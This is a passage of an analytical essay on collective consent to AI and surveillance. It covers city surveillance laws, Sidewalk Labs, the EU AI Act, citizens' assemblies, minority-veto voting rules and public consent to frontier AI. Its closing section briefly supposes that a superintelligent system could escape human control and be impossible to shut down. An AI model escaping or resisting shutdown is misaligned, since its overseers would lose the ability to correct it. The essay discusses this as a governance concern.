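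A council can withdraw its consent to cameras much more easily than its consent to a trained model. But switching off a camera does not retrieve data that others have already seen. San José Spotlight (2026) reports that unauthorised police agencies had searched Mountain View's licence-plate data for more than a year before the council found out. According to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026), outside agencies also searched Santa Cruz's data on behalf of federal law enforcement, including immigration officers.

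Approval may not settle the matter either. Eight months after Oakland's council voted for its Flock network, the city still had not signed the contract, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026).

### Weak points in the city laws

Oakland's law is among the strongest. Its council may approve a technology only after considering the advisory commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Yet Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found that the commission's nine volunteers, who had no full-time staff, had to extract information from the police and other departments. A lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents that the commission had requested. Getting information is as much of a problem here as it was for the Xinka at Escobal, even though the proposer is a public body.

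Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents campaigned against it for years, but the council voted to renew it in September 2020. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted police to have every available tool. Each spoke for some of the city's residents, and the council treated Petty's objection as one preference among several, although the people most likely to be misidentified had more to lose.

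Detroit passed a surveillance ordinance in 2021 that requires a hearing and a council vote before police adopt new technology. The ordinance exempts "exigent circumstances", and police decide what those are. Cities need some exception for emergencies, but it would be safer if the exception expired after a few weeks and police then had to ask the council, because an open-ended exception lets police decide when they need consent.

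Mayors can also block or delay such laws. Lawfare reports that the mayor of Northampton, Massachusetts, vetoed one in 2017, and that the mayor's office in St. Louis delayed another for at least six months.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes extending the same process to other government software. An agency that wanted an algorithm to assess benefit claims, for instance, would publish a report justifying it, discuss the report at an open meeting and wait for elected representatives to approve or reject the plan. This would be much better than buying the software without telling the public. But benefit claimants are usually a small minority of voters, so the representatives who consent would again mostly represent other people.

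### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

In Toronto, people disagreed about who was entitled to consent. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a development agency set up by the federal, provincial and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a neighbourhood on a 12-acre lakeside site called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs wanted to use sensors to measure traffic, energy use and how people moved through public spaces.

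Asking every passer-by for permission was impractical, so the company proposed an independent trust to approve or reject uses of the data. The trust would have been a kind of consent body, but the company that wanted the data had designed it. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned in October 2018 because other firms collecting data there would not have to remove people's identities from it immediately.

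The plan needed approval from Waterfront Toronto's directors and, for some parts, from the governments. None of these bodies clearly represented the people the sensors would record. Hardly anyone lived on the site, so a vote of current residents would have missed future tenants, workers and visitors. In 2019 the company agreed to drop the trust and its plans for a much larger area. It abandoned the project in May 2020, before the directors' final vote, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

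Opponents had won concessions and reasonably saw the outcome as a victory. But the public had no formal way to refuse consent. If the company had stayed, an appointed board might have voted to let the project go ahead.

### Assessments and notices under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to assess some high-risk systems and to tell people about them, but it does not require anyone's consent. Before a public body first uses AI to help decide on welfare benefits, for example, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment covers how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services, and to those that use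 AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance.

The organisation writes the assessment itself and notifies a regulator of the results. The act's preamble suggests that the organisation could involve representatives of affected groups, but it is not required to. If those groups object, the organisation may still go ahead.

Under the EU's AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Organisations must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A nurse would learn that software was evaluating her, but the act would not give her a right to refuse it. National law might give her works council that right, because the act leaves stronger national protections for workers in place.

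These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators postponed them that year, and they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, benefits and policing.

An assessment can still help those who have the power to refuse a system, such as a works council, which could use it in negotiations. Some of the act's bans protect people more firmly than consent would. Since February 2025, the act has prohibited systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and an employer cannot avoid that ban by persuading employees to agree.

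### People who could not refuse

Since August 2016, a computer model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored families reported to the county's hotline for suspected child maltreatment. The score helps staff decide whether to investigate. The county told the public that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena read eight official documents about the tool and found that the participants were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents records that a family scored by the tool took part.

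Families who had been investigated might have questioned whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child, but the county's ethical review mainly assessed whether the predictions were accurate. Pandey and Saxena also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that the tool's scores alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9 per cent by using their own judgment.

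Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies tend to record the kinds of participation that cannot stop a project, such as meetings held and comments received. They studied only 22 documents from three places, which is too few to show how widespread this is, and officials may have spoken to families whom the documents don't mention. Still, nothing in the county's documents suggests that affected families could have changed the decision.

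Refugees can have even less choice. From 2018, the UN refugee agency and Bangladesh collected fingerprints and other details from Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar, and issued them identity cards for receiving aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar data on hundreds of thousands of the refugees so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed for a 2021 report said that staff had told them the registration was for aid and had not mentioned Myanmar. The agency replied that it had asked permission to share the data and that people who refused would still have received help.

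Even if staff did ask, a person who depends on an agency for food may not believe that refusing is safe. The refugees also had no recognised body that could negotiate for them. The agency could have made consent more voluntary by issuing the aid cards first and asking on another day about sharing their data with Myanmar, with someone independent to explain the question. But sharing fingerprints with the government people have fled is so dangerous that banning it would protect them better than any consent form.

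### A proposal for veto bodies

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving affected communities a share in a binding veto. They focus mainly on universities whose AI research ends up in weapons or surveillance. Medical review boards can stop a study before it starts, but they protect its participants and have no say over how others use the results. Sahoo and colleagues want committees that could stop a university from transferring or deploying technology, but not from doing the research.

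A sample charter describes how a review committee with veto power might work. Its eight members would be three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could start a review. The committee would have 30 days to decide and would publish its reasons. A veto would need five votes and a credible risk of a kind defined in advance, such as mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Researchers could appeal a veto, and the committee would revisit each one every year.

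Sahoo and colleagues write that affected communities should control these bodies, but their charter gives communities only two of the eight seats. If both representatives voted to stop a facial recognition contract, they would still need three other votes. The other six members could also veto a project that the community wanted. This looks more like a university committee that includes community members than a community veto. Requiring both representatives to consent to any transfer would be closer to the stated aim, though it would make choosing those two people much more important.

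The proposal answers three objections:

- Political capture. A government could use such a committee to suppress research that embarrasses it. Sahoo and colleagues rely on narrow triggers, published decisions and appeals to prevent this. They also argue that some risk of abuse is better than having no constraint at all. But elsewhere they list publication as a point at which a veto could have slowed the spread of facial recognition, which weakens their promise to leave research alone.
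- Slower research. They expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which is short compared with projects that last years. A company that releases new models every few months would find it a heavier burden.
- Legitimacy. Critics may ask who appointed the committee. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that researchers could elect its members, or that institutions could appoint them openly. Neither method gives the people under surveillance a vote.

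There is little evidence that a veto would work. In the paper's simple mathematical model, responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more organisations handle a technology. With *n* organisations, each with a probability *α* of coordinating, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six organisations and *α* = 0.95, this is about 13 per cent. Adding a veto raises it to 100 per cent, but only because Sahoo and colleagues assume that a veto always works. They admit that, in practice, a website that hosts AI models cannot control users in other countries or people who copy the code and share it elsewhere.

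### Where refusal tied to a place falls short

Unlike a mine, a language model that people reach over the internet has no site for residents to block. A town council can keep a chatbot out of its own offices, but residents can still use it on their phones, and a fraudster abroad can use a voice generator to impersonate their relatives. The staff in the Hamburg case needed only a browser to use AI. A local power to refuse AI therefore works best against an institution that uses it on people, such as a hospital, employer or police force, and has much less effect on the company that made the model.

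Software also changes after people have consented to it. A mine can usually expand only with more land or new permits, whereas a supplier can add face searches to cameras that are already installed. The American Civil Liberties Union's model law treats a technology as new, and so requires another vote, if its capabilities differ significantly from the approved version. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the council knows about the update. With an annual review, the council might find out eleven months late. Contracts could require suppliers to leave new functions switched off until the council approves them.

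The people who bear the risks may have no vote where the decision is made. Santa Cruz's license plate cameras recorded drivers from other towns, whose own councils had no say. An immigrant stopped after a search of the plate data might never have lived in the city. Mining has a similar problem because pollution flows downstream, but the river's course makes it possible to predict roughly who will be harmed. That is harder with plate data, which can reach an agency across the country within seconds.

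A refusal can also deny a benefit to people elsewhere. If one district rejects plate readers, police in the next may lose track of a car carrying an abducted child. If a small hospital refuses to share records with a regional system that detects sepsis, the system may perform worse for similar patients at other hospitals. These are stronger reasons to override a refusal than most AI developers have, because identifiable people could be harmed. But they depend on the system working, and the institution that wants it should have to prove that with independent tests.

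German law deals with part of this problem by moving decisions to a higher level. If a company needs the same software at every plant, a company-wide works council negotiates over it, and a group works council can do so for several related companies. One plant then cannot block a system that all the others need. However, representatives from other plants may accept software on behalf of the staff it harms most. Giving the worst-affected plant a veto would protect its staff, but would again let one plant block a system the others need. Employees outside Germany, such as workers in Kenya who label the training data for the same software, have no seat on any of these councils.

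## Citizens' assemblies and voting rules for collective consent

Works councils, unions and city councils can negotiate or vote on behalf of the people they represent. The users of a photo-sharing website and the strangers in the background of their pictures have no such body. Researchers have suggested that groups like these could give or refuse consent through a panel chosen by lot, or through a voting rule that lets a minority block the options it finds worst. Both are still only proposals. The choice of voting rule matters less than who votes and which options they can choose from.

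### A panel chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected residents who study a question, discuss it and advise politicians. Ireland has held them on same-sex marriage and abortion. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting them into consent assemblies, which would make decisions about data use on behalf of a whole population. These are meant as an alternative to the consent notices on websites, which few people read and which never reach friends who appear in a user's photographs.

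A consent assembly would work in six steps:

1. A company or regulator submits a written request that explains what it wants to do with the data, why, and the likely impact. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, runs the assembly.
2. The organisers select the members. For an ordinary citizens' assembly, they invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and draw 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the panel resembles the population in age, gender, income and so on. A consent assembly might also need a mix of attitudes to privacy.
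3. The members learn about the request from the company and from independent lawyers and engineers.
4. They deliberate about one purpose at a time, such as improving a website's design, and can then set different terms for different kinds of company or data. Holding a separate assembly for every company would take too many assemblies.
5. They consent, consent with conditions, or refuse. A recommendation should have the support of at least 75 per cent of members.
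6. When the technology or the law changes, a new panel reconsiders the decision.

Kyi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case about generative AI. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for pictures their users uploaded years ago. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but the platforms are unsure whether this covers AI training, so they request an assembly. It includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in the pictures. The assembly refuses because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed. The start-up could ask again about pictures that people uploaded after they knew about the technology.

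Kyi and colleagues wrote this ending themselves as part of a design exercise, so it is not evidence of what a real panel would decide. An expert on citizens' assemblies checked whether the scenarios were realistic, but nobody has held a consent assembly, and the researchers say the idea needs empirical work.

The researchers list three drawbacks to replacing consent notices with citizens' assemblies. Individuals would lose some control over their own data. The change would take a long time, because companies, regulators and users have all adapted to the notices. Companies might also try to manipulate an assembly, as they have manipulated the design of the notices. The researchers suggest letting individuals opt out, holding assemblies online to save time, and using organisers with no stake in the result.

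Kyi and colleagues want assemblies partly for cases in which nobody can trace the people in the data. The opt-out is of limited help in those cases, because a company that can't find someone to ask for consent will also struggle to remove that person's pictures. Kyi and colleagues also concede that an assembly's decision may not be specific enough to count as consent under European data protection law. The decision might work better as a default that each person can accept or change.

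The 75 per cent rule also leaves deadlocks unresolved. If 60 of 100 members vote to refuse, neither side has enough support, and the paper does not say whether the company may go ahead. If it may, the company would need only 26 allies on the panel to avoid a refusal. Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a project cannot proceed unless the community agrees, and a consent assembly would need the same rule. Even a clear refusal would not bind anyone under this design. Kyi and colleagues hope that regulators and companies would follow it, and ask them to give reasons if they don't.

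In the invented case, the regulator also holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people, because AI systems have harmed them. Kyi and colleagues suggest that such a group's decision could apply to its own members. That could work for settings on a website, but a start-up cannot easily train on a group photograph for only some of the people in it.

Representatives for people who have none can also be chosen without a lottery. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a programme of representatives for people about whom AI systems make decisions, based on public engagement in drug development. Such representatives might know more than a random panel about, for example, losing a benefit because of a software error. But whoever chose them could favour people who are easy to work with.

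### What assemblies on AI have changed

A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the university centre that organised the assembly sent a survey to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered and 177 volunteered to take part, about 2.5 per cent of the 7,000. The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers.

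The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw partly corrected this. People with a university education made up 44 per cent of respondents, 49 per cent of volunteers and 38 per cent of the final panel. But organisers can correct only for the characteristics they measure, and a weighted draw cannot add the views of people unwilling to spend two weekends discussing AI.

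The members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and stronger copyright. Because a university had convened the members, they could do little more than present the proposals "in the hope that they will be well received".

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by Hélène Landemore, reviews these exercises. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on one of its programmes.

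| Organiser | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained a version of its model on them, and its answers were less biased in some areas |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Funded ten teams to try out ways of gathering public input | Nothing close to what OpenAI's reach could support, in Landemore's view |
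| Meta, 2022 | Held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality | Two smaller forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people |

Of these experiments, Landemore credits only Anthropic's with changing a model, and the change does not seem to have lasted. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

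Governments have mostly collected opinions or discussed holding assemblies. California invited all its residents to say what they wanted from AI policy, and in October 2026 it published a report that will "help guide" decisions, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Residents chose whether to take part, so those who did probably had strong views or spare time.

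An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It did so again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in the UK.

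South Korea's government planned for citizens and experts to discuss jobs, basic income support and access to AI in September and October 2026, with final recommendations due by the end of the year, according to 정 (2026), in *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정*.

The organisers of these exercises never asked participants to permit or refuse a particular system. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning that online participation can attract many people without giving them any influence, unless an institution commits to using the results. Ireland has such a commitment for its assemblies on other subjects. A parliamentary committee reviews their recommendations and reports to the government. This duty is much weaker than a duty to obey a refusal, but no AI company has accepted even this for the exercises Landemore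 describes.

### Voting rules that let a minority block

Assemblies usually reach broad agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, nine in ten proposals had the support of more than 70 per cent of members. But a large majority can still impose a decision on a small group that will bear most of the harm.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) model collective consent mathematically. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones she accepts. A rule then determines the set of options to which the group consents. The set may contain all, some or none of the options, and somebody else later chooses one option from it.

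Suppose a city of 1,000 residents is considering street cameras. Most would go in one district, where all 120 residents object. The other 880 residents approve.

The simplest rule is an approval threshold, under which an option passes if at least a fixed share of voters accept it. The cameras have 88 per cent support, so they pass at a threshold of 50 per cent and at the 75 per cent that Kyi and colleagues suggest. A consent assembly would probably reach the same result. If it had 100 members who mirrored the city, 12 would come from the district, and they would have to persuade 14 others to block consent.

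Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option separately, treat all voters and options alike, and never reject an option because it gained support. But a threshold only counts approvals, so it gives the same result whether the 120 objectors are scattered people with mild doubts or neighbours who all rank the cameras last.

To protect a group like the neighbours, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Roughly, a group with 12 per cent of the voters should be able to rule out the worst 12 per cent of the options. Take a group S containing |S| of the *n* voters. It can block an option *c* if both of these conditions hold:

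- Everyone in S disapproves of *c*.
- The options that everyone in S prefers to *c* make up more than a fraction 1 − |S|/*n* of the menu.

The options that no group can block form the "disapproval veto core". For the 120 residents, the fraction is 1 − 120/1,000, or 0.88.

If the menu contains only "cameras" and "no cameras", the district prefers one of the two options, or 0.5 of the menu, to the cameras. This is less than 0.88, so the district cannot block the cameras. Only a group of more than 500 people could block them on this menu, so a rule meant to protect minorities gives them no protection on a yes-or-no question.

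Suppose the city offers ten versions of the system, which differ in where the cameras go, how long the police keep the recordings and who may search them. The district rejects all ten and agrees on how to rank them, while everyone else accepts all ten. The district prefers nine of the ten versions to its worst one, and 0.9 is more than 0.88, so the district can block that version. It prefers only eight to its second worst, and 0.8 is less than 0.88, so that version passes, along with the eight it ranks higher.

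Dong and colleagues also propose an "approval-weighted" variant, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option. A group *S* can block option *c* if all its members disapprove of *c* and |*S*| divided by the number of approvers is more than 1 minus the share of the menu that the whole group prefers to *c*. For the district, this ratio is 120/880, or about 0.14. The variant makes blocking easier for large minorities than for small ones, and no option passes unless at least half of the voters approve of it.

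| Who votes | Options | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 residents | Cameras or no cameras | Cameras pass | Cameras pass; blocking them takes 501 people | Cameras pass; blocking them takes 334 people |
| All 1,000 residents | Ten versions | All ten pass | The district blocks its worst version | The district blocks its worst version |
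| The district's 120 residents | Cameras or no cameras | Cameras fail | Cameras fail | Cameras fail |

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on 1,048 decisions. In 319, people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. Another 600 were simulated elections, and nine came from surveys about real political elections. Of the remaining 120, half were about who should receive a donated kidney and half were about dilemmas for self-driving cars. For these, Dong and colleagues used people's stated or estimated values to work out which options those people would accept.

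The majority threshold sometimes passed an option that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. This failure occurred in 50 of the 319 decisions about AI answers, 115 of the simulated elections and 37 of the 60 kidney decisions, but never in the political or self-driving data.

The basic veto core failed in the opposite way, by passing unpopular options. In 52 of the decisions about AI answers, and in every political, kidney and self-driving decision, it passed at least one option that fewer than half of voters accepted. In the political data, only 4 per cent of voters typically approved of the least popular option it passed. The approval-weighted variant avoided both failures on all five datasets.

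The rule was certain to avoid these failures because its definition excludes them. The experiments also show that the other rules fail often enough to matter. They do not show that a group outvoted under the approval-weighted variant would regard the result as fair, and none of the people in the datasets was deciding whether to give collective consent. The mathematics also assumes that voters answer honestly, although a district that understood the rule might have reasons to misreport its ranking.

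The variant also passes options that some people reject, even when everybody accepts another option. Of the decisions about AI answers, 175 included at least one answer that all participants accepted, and in most of these the variant also passed other answers. Dong and colleagues remove these contested options with a further rule that compares options in pairs. On the kidney data, the combined rule left hardly more than one option, far short of a list of everything a society could tolerate.

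### Who votes, and who writes the menu

Whoever chooses the options can remove the district's veto without changing the voting rule. If there are nine versions of the camera system, the district can block the one it likes least, since 8/9 is about 0.889, but if there are eight it can't block any, since 7/8 is 0.875. An official could therefore remove the veto by merging two similar versions. The official could also add an extreme version, such as one with cameras pointing into people's bedrooms. The district would rank that version last and be able to block only that one, so the plan the city wanted would pass.

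A longer list of versions helps the district only a little. With 100 versions, it could block the 11 it likes least, and the city could still choose any of the other 89.

Changing the electorate has a much larger effect. If only the district votes on "cameras" or "no cameras", the cameras fail under all three rules. But the menu still matters: if it listed ten versions of the cameras and left out "no cameras", the basic veto core would keep the version the district disliked least, because nothing on the menu would be better. The majority threshold and the approval-weighted variant would reject all ten, since nobody in the district accepts any of them.

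Deciding who votes and which options they vote on therefore matters more than choosing among these rules, which can be applied only after both are settled. District residents should arguably decide because they will live under the cameras and suffer most of the mistaken stops. But the cameras may also help solve crimes against people who live in other districts, which is a reason to let the whole city vote. If objectors could always demand a smaller electorate, it could shrink to a single street or house.

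A reasonable compromise is to require both the city and any district that the system treats differently from the rest to agree. Whichever electorate is chosen, someone other than the proposer should define it before the vote, and the ballot should always include "none of these".

Consent assemblies have the same problem, because the organisers decide whose names go into the lottery. An assembly drawn only from people who had uploaded pictures to a platform might answer the start-up differently from one that also included the strangers in those pictures.

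### Whether this is ordinary democracy under another name

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about populations rather than individuals. One customer's data help a company make predictions about other customers, so giving each person control over her own data cannot settle which uses are acceptable. Viljoen concludes that data should be a "democratic medium", meaning that the public should decide through democratic institutions how companies and governments may use data.

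A critic could take this as a reason to drop the word "consent". Parliaments set taxes and speed limits, and nobody says that the voters who lost have consented to them. A consent assembly that only gives advice is a consultation. If its refusal is binding, a hundred unelected people can overrule politicians whom voters can remove. Steel's argument about medical trials, that a community gives its permission by making laws, supports the same conclusion.

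The main reply is that a consent rule makes a company wait for approval before it acts. Ordinary law lets the company do whatever is not prohibited, and a parliament will rarely vote on a particular training set. An assembly can also include residents who are not citizens and cannot vote, and its members can spend several days on one question, whereas a voter chooses a party for its positions on dozens.

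The critic is right to object to the word "consent", because the 120 residents whom the city outvotes have not given it, and officials should not tell them that they have. The objection to the assemblies themselves is weaker. A parliament could create consent assemblies by law, decide which uses of AI need their approval and specify when it may override them, much as the Northern Territory's statute does for mining. The assemblies would then be part of democratic government, and it would not matter much that they are not entirely new.

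However, none of this would allow a national assembly to consent for an Indigenous people, which under FPIC decides through its own institutions. If a Norwegian lottery picked two Sámi members, they could contribute to the discussion but would have no authority to consent on behalf of the Sámi.

### Consent to frontier AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, affects too many people for any single district to decide about it. If it put millions out of work, or if humans lost control of it, the harm would cross borders.

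In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

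This resembles a consent rule, because development would have to wait until the public agreed. But the statement does not specify who counts as the public, how many of them must agree or how to determine whether they agree.

The institute's own evidence is a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did". But the poll covered only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence",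 a figure that seems to include everyone who did not choose unregulated development.

The poll is good evidence that Americans are worried, but it is not a refusal of consent, because its respondents had not heard the arguments on both sides or considered particular conditions. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of public opinion on different proposals.

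A vote on superintelligence would face the same problems as the camera vote. If Americans alone approved it, the other 96 per cent of humanity would share the risk without having voted. A worldwide vote would include them but leave small groups with almost no power. Indigenous people, for example, are 6.2 per cent of humanity. Even if they all voted together, the disapproval veto core would let them block an option only if there were at least 17 to choose from.

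Requiring everyone's agreement would not work, because a refusal also has consequences for other people. One person could deny a cure to every patient waiting for it. But if superintelligence caused human extinction, the majority could not exempt or compensate the minority it had outvoted. That is a strong argument for requiring much wider support for superintelligence than for street cameras, though it does not establish whether the threshold should be 70 or 95 per cent.

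Landemore would begin by having companies' existing chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, which could produce draft principles within months. Online discussions would then test the draft, and local and national assemblies would lead to a global assembly that could change or replace the draft. No court could enforce the result, but governments might damage their reputations by ignoring it, as they do when they ignore the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

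Landemore admits that chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and that many models have more extreme values than people do. The companies that want permission would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be collecting and summarising the public's answers, much as Ecuador let an oil company seek the agreement of the Sarayaku. She accepts this for the sake of speed, since no government or international body can reach so many people at once.

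In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the pace of frontier AI should ease. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, argues that neither companies nor governments will slow down unless they trust their rivals to do the same. It proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, set the pace. Such an assembly might be more credible than evaluators the companies choose. But it could not stop a training run by itself, so it would depend on the US and Chinese governments to enforce its decisions.

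*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that a citizens' assembly should judge how much risk a society will accept and later review whether institutions acted legitimately, while experts should diagnose technical failures and officials should handle emergencies within limits the assembly has set in advance. This division fits the two conditions in the superintelligence statement. Scientists would estimate how likely a system is to escape human control, and the public would decide whether that risk is acceptable.

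If scientists cannot agree on an estimate, though, the public cannot give informed consent. It might also be unable to withdraw consent later, since people may have no way to shut down a system more capable than they are. Asking for consent at each stage, for example before every large increase in capability, would at least let people decide with more recent evidence. But a large citizens' assembly meets for about 20 days, usually spread over months, and the developer might finish training its next model before the assembly has decided about the current one.
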